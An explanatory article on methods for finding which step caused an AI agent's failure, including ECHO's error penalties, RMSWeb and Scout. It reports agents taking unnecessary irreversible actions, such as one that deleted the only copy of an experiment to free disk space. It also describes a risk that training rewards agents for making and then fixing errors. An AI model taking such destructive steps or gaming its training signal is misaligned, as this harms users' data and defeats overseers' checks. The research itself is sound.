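This doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because a label can name a real mistake that the agent usually notices and repairs, and such a mistake doesn't lower the chance of success on average. The measurement also depends on the agent, as do the value functions used in training. If an agent always misreads a certain file, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, so it doesn't drop at that step. The point of no return depends on the agent too, because a better agent might still rescue the run.

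Many of these failures had no single faulty step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps. Rahman and colleagues similarly found no turning point in about 43 percent of their failed runs. Even the restarts can't reliably locate the largest drop. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, with about 276 continuations per run, it found the exact step only 28 percent of the time.

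The point of no return is easier to establish and more useful to someone deciding when to stop the agent. Based on the measured success rates, the researchers calculated that restarting the task at the best moment would raise the average success rate from 44 to 57 percent. Restarting at the step a language model labeled as the mistake would lower it slightly, partly because the two newest models also found "mistakes" in eight of ten successful runs. The researchers then actually restarted the agent at the measured moments in 30 of the runs. It succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 percent if it had carried on. But finding those moments took hundreds of continuations per run, far more work than trying the task again, so the method is better suited to checking warning signals that need less computation than to live use.

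### When a run can't be replayed

Shen and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the runs they tried to rebuild. These runs failed the check in step 2 because their commands printed values that changed each time. The researchers' containers had no network connection, which kept outside systems from interfering.

An agent that buys things or sends messages is harder to replay. A website may have changed by the time an engineer restarts the run, and the other people involved have already reacted to what the agent did. Repeating the agent's actions for real would also send any emails a second time. Engineers can replay such a run only against a simulated copy of the outside world, so the result depends on how accurately the copy matches the real one, as in the replays of the Tempe crash.

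Some actions also destroy what a replay would need. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Inside a container, an engineer can restore the files and let the agent try again, but the experiment is lost on the original machine.

### Four kinds of responsibility

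Training can use blame for individual steps without replaying anything. In *ECHO*, the method of Diao and colleagues for judging steps by what the agent could see at the time, a language model sorts the steps that involve an error into four types:

- A *new error* departs from a requirement although information the agent could see should have prevented it.
- An *inherited consequence* builds on an earlier error that nothing has yet revealed.
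- A *missed correction* leaves an error in place although the agent can see it and could fix it.
- A *successful correction* repairs a visible error, and a tool's response confirms the repair.

The earlier example of the shopping agent with the wrong product has two more steps. The agent switches to the right product, then pays by credit card although the user allowed only a gift card. Each step gets a correction, which training adds to the ordinary signal for whether the whole run succeeded. With the settings that Diao and colleagues used, the corrections would be roughly as follows, if the task has only these two requirements and the payment can't be reversed:

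| Step | Action | Type | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | selects the wrong product | new error | −0.13 |
| 2 | checks its stock | inherited consequence | 0 |
| 3 | keeps using it after the message | missed correction | −0.13 |
| 4 | switches to the right product | successful correction | +0.07 |
| 5 | pays by credit card | new error | −0.24 |

Each penalty starts from a weight, which is 0.25 for the bad decision itself plus 0.75 times the step's share of the damage. The damage is the requirement's share of the task, here one half, multiplied by one half if the damage is reversible and by one if it isn't. The wrong product can be reversed, so its damage is 0.25. Steps 1 and 3 both contributed to it, and ECHO divides damage equally among contributing steps, so each has a weight of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.34. If each step bore the full damage, the agent would be penalized twice for one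 wrong product. The payment error has a weight of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.63. ECHO then scales the three penalties down so that they add up to 0.5, the most that any run can lose. These figures ignore a further adjustment that adds as much as 50 percent to the weight of errors that spread.

The same kind of calculation would give step 4 a credit of 0.22, more than the 0.13 the agent lost at step 1. Training could then reward an agent for making errors and fixing them. ECHO therefore limits the credit for repairing the agent's own error to half the penalty for making it, which is 0.07 here. The limit doesn't apply to errors from outside, such as a fault in the data the agent started with.

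Diao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the corrections for a run can't add up to a net reward for repairing self-made errors. Even with this limit, training can make the original error more likely. They construct a case in which the same parameters control both the error and its repair, so strengthening the repair also strengthens the error.

ECHO has two safeguards against the judge's mistakes. The judge assesses up to eight steps per run. It picks up to six of them after reading the whole run, and two others serve as a check for errors it overlooked. ECHO also discards any category of verdict unless a comparison with human annotators shows, with high confidence, that at most 10 percent of such verdicts are wrong. Steps whose verdicts are discarded receive no correction.

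### What ECHO's training achieved

Diao and colleagues trained two versions of an open language model, Qwen3, with four and eight billion adjustable numbers (4B and 8B). The training tasks were 92 simulated customer-service requests from a benchmark called τ²-Bench. They then tested the models on six benchmarks of tool use. The table gives scores in percent for the untrained model, the best competing method and ECHO:

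| Benchmark | 4B: untrained | Best other | ECHO | 8B: untrained | Best other | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 (multi-turn) | 25.38 | 38.89 | 41.24 | 28.88 | 43.70 | 49.17 |
| BFCL-v4 | 38.61 | 52.92 | 53.71 | 41.58 | 55.72 | 56.91 |
| τ-bench | 33.44 | 48.78 | 50.77 | 36.65 | 49.10 | 50.59 |
| τ²-Bench | 15.83 | 33.05 | 35.81 | 26.44 | 40.16 | 40.56 |
| ToolSandbox | 52.89 | 68.24 | 76.36 | 59.74 | 68.85 | 74.42 |
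| ACEBench (agent tasks) | 55.28 | 63.33 | 62.46 | 60.00 | 60.70 | 60.08 |

ECHO came first on five of the six benchmarks at each size. Its largest lead at both sizes was on ToolSandbox, which was not used in its training. Some of its other leads were small, such as 0.40 points on τ²-Bench at 8B. On ACEBench, the larger model hardly improved.

The competing methods also differ from ECHO in their training tasks and simulated environments, so this table doesn't isolate the effect of assigning blame correctly. A second comparison isolates it better because it changes only the training signal. On τ²-Bench with an 8B model, ECHO scored 9.5 points higher than the same training with a reward only for the final result. Penalizing only the first error the judge found gained 6.7 of those points. On the multi-turn benchmark, penalizing every error was the best of the simpler schemes and gave about half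 of ECHO's 8.8-point gain. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having any signal about individual steps, and ECHO's more detailed assignment of blame adds the rest.

Diao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, and each removal lowered the scores on both benchmarks. Removing the separate judgment based on what the agent could see at the time lowered them most, and removing the limit on repair credit lowered them least. The choice of judge also mattered, and the judge that trained the best agent did not have the highest score on a tool-use benchmark.

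### Comparing a failed run with a successful one

ECHO depends on a judge's opinion of one run. Another approach is to look for the point where a failed run and a successful run of the same task diverge. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train agents that operate a web browser.

Their program searches the two runs backward from the end and selects the last important divergence, a pair of steps where the agents were in similar situations but acted differently. It compares the page address, the visible parts of the page, the agent's notes and how far the run had progressed. It ignores differences that consist only of searching, scrolling, waiting or going back. A language model also suggests what kind of failure occurred, and the program favors steps that fit the suggestion.

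Looking for the last divergence makes sense if the situations match exactly, because the successful run then shows that the failed run had not yet entered a dead-end state. But the situations are only similar. The failed agent may have set a wrong filter ten steps earlier that is no longer visible on the page, in which case its run was already in a dead-end state. The program may also pick a difference that had nothing to do with the failure, because two agents can complete the same task in different ways.

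Liu and colleagues did not check whether the selected steps caused the failures, because they needed only good practice examples. From each pair, they kept the situation and the successful agent's action, which gave them about 4,500 examples, and trained the agent to choose similar actions. On three benchmarks of live websites, this second stage of training raised success rates by 2.4 to 7.0 points for an 8B model and by 1.2 to 7.7 points for a 32B model. These gains also reflect a new training algorithm, so they don't measure how well the program finds the critical step.

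### Better agents, but no bans

ECHO and RMSWeb both adjust the agent using the steps identified as causing a failure, which makes errors less common but doesn't rule any out. After training with ECHO, the 8B model still failed about three fifths of the τ²-Bench tasks. Diao and colleagues present their method as a tool for training, not for intervening while an agent works.

The work closest to a written safety rule is by Deng and colleagues. They passed their diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for the agent. On later tasks, accuracy was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own diagnoses. This resembles the driving study in which an expert wrote a rule after each crash, except that nothing forces the agent to follow the instructions.

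Rahman and colleagues used Scout to choose the most promising of several attempts at the same task. This raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on a benchmark of computer tasks and from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on a software repair benchmark. Choosing among finished attempts keeps a bad result from being used, but it can't undo what an agent did during an attempt.

None of these methods bans the step it blames, and for many failures a ban would make little sense. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 81 percent of the steps with the largest drop only read something, such as a file or a search result. The researchers suggest that the failure often came from how the agent interpreted what it had read. Forbidding the file search at step 6 would have blocked a reasonable action without correcting the misunderstanding.

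Destructive actions are better candidates for the faulty step, because the action itself does the harm. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that the benchmark had scored as successful. None was necessary, and three quarters were irreversible. Recognizing such an action beforehand is harder than naming it as the cause afterward. A scan for suspicious text patterns missed 77 percent of them, and the researchers could find those only by having a language model read the whole run. A filter that blocked every deletion would have saved the experiment on the full disk, but it would also have stopped the agent from clearing temporary files. To tell the two apart, the filter would have to check whether another copy existed.
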